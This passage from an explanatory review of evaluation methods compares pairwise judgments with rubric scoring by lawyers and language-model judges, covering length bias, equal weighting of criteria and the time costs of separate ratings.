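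Yang and colleagues also suggest that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one alone. Neither explanation shows that rubrics are worse in general, since better criteria might have separated the levels. All eight language models tested as judges also did better with comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher level 89% of the time when comparing answers, but only 46.5% when scoring them with the rubric. GPT-5.4 gave better answers more points for useful content but also deducted more for faults, perhaps because longer answers contain more to object to.

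Length may explain much of the advantage of comparisons. The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. To test this, Yang and colleagues had 12 lawyers return and judge 300 pairs in which the excellent answer was unchanged but a new lower-level answer was the longer one. The lawyers preferred the excellent answer in 43.7% of these pairs, down from 70.3% originally.

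If length helped the excellent answer before as much as it hurt it afterwards, the two effects can be separated:

- Before: 50 + quality + length = 70.3
- After: 50 + quality − length = 43.7

Solving these gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance is tied to length. With length balanced, lawyers would favour the excellent answer 57% of the time. That is a little above the 54.2% for rubrics, though the two figures cover different sets of answers and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

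Some of the 13.3 points may reflect real quality, because a longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions. The new lower-level answers may also have improved as they got longer. But the result resembles the earlier illustration of raters who all like length. Combining many such comparisons produces a very stable ranking, and in this case the ranking was correct largely because the better answers were longer.

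The experiment also provides little evidence about different priorities. All six qualities rose together, so almost any weighting of them would favour the higher level. Concision wasn't among the six, and a lawyer who wanted a short memo could sensibly have chosen a lower-level answer. This might help explain why lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The more experienced lawyers may also have found the supposedly excellent answers no better than the lower-level ones.

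In a further test, Yang and colleagues gave answers mixed levels, such as excellent precision with intermediate completeness. Only GPT-5.4 judged these, and comparisons were again more accurate, by 58% to 45%. To decide which mixed answer was better, the researchers averaged each answer's six levels, counting every quality equally. They had to choose weights before they could measure which method was more accurate.

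### Counting every criterion equally

Giving every requirement equal weight may not match how people judge an answer as a whole. Huynh and colleagues examined 250 answers that language models had written to 50 instructions. Three experts gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 and judged whether it met each requirement in the instruction. The share of requirements it was judged to have met, all counted equally, served as a second score.

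Huynh and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate the answers in the same two ways. They measured its agreement with the experts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Tau was 0.54 for overall scores. For the share of requirements met, it was 0.46 when GPT-4o judged one requirement at a time and 0.17 when GPT-4o judged them all at once.

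Most of the drop to 0.17 probably occurred because GPT-4o tended to answer "yes" to every requirement when it judged them all together. Huynh and colleagues suggest that counting requirements equally ignores how much each one matters, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they counted the experts' answers equally too.

A better test of equal weights is to compare the experts' overall scores with their own yes-or-no answers. Tau between the two was 0.53. If there were no ties, they would disagree on the order of about 23% of pairs of answers. Unequal weights could cause these disagreements, but so could mistakes or qualities missing from the list of requirements. Results for student essays were mixed. On one essay task, GPT-4o agreed with human raters more on most single criteria than on the overall score, but on two others it usually agreed more on the overall score.

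### The costs of separate ratings

Any list of aspects can leave out something that matters, and training makes the omission worse. Wu and colleagues showed this by removing one reward model at a time. Without the relevance model, answers became 76% longer and the language model copied large parts of the passages. The share of clauses without a relevance fault fell from 52% to 25%. Without the factuality model, the language model made up more information. An overall preference at least lets raters object to faults missing from the list.

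Adding up scores also assumes that a strength in one aspect can always make up for a weakness in another. Suppose factuality has a weight of 0.4, and completeness and concision have 0.3 each:

| | Factuality | Completeness | Concision | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer F | 2 | 10 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Answer G | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.4 |

Answer F wins although most of it is false. A reader would probably say that covering every point doesn't help if the points are wrong. The developer could set a minimum score for factuality. The kind of rule that Noothigattu and colleagues learn can include such minimums because it doesn't have to be a sum, but learning flexible rules takes much more data. Five criteria with ten possible scores each give 100,000 combinations, about 11 times the number of reviews that Noothigattu and colleagues had.

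Separate ratings usually take more time as well. Scoring the aspects first roughly doubled the time that Hwang and colleagues' experts spent on each set of reports. Yang and colleagues' lawyers took more than twice as long to apply a rubric to one answer as to compare two, and someone had to write the rubrics first. Wu and colleagues report that marking the errors in one answer took as long as comparing four answers, about six minutes per question.

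Comparisons lose this advantage if a developer wants to compare every pair in a large set. Ten answers make 45 pairs, which would take 86 minutes to compare at the lawyers' median speed, while scoring each answer once with a rubric would take 47. Rubric scores are also easier to reuse, because raters can score a new answer on its own, and a developer who changes the weights can recalculate every total without asking the raters again.

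Raters can also give an overall verdict after scoring the separate aspects. This adds little work, because they have already read the answers, and it can help the developer find missing aspects. If the weighted total favours one answer and the rater chooses the other, the rater can say whether they made a mistake, would use different weights, or noticed something the listed aspects don't cover.
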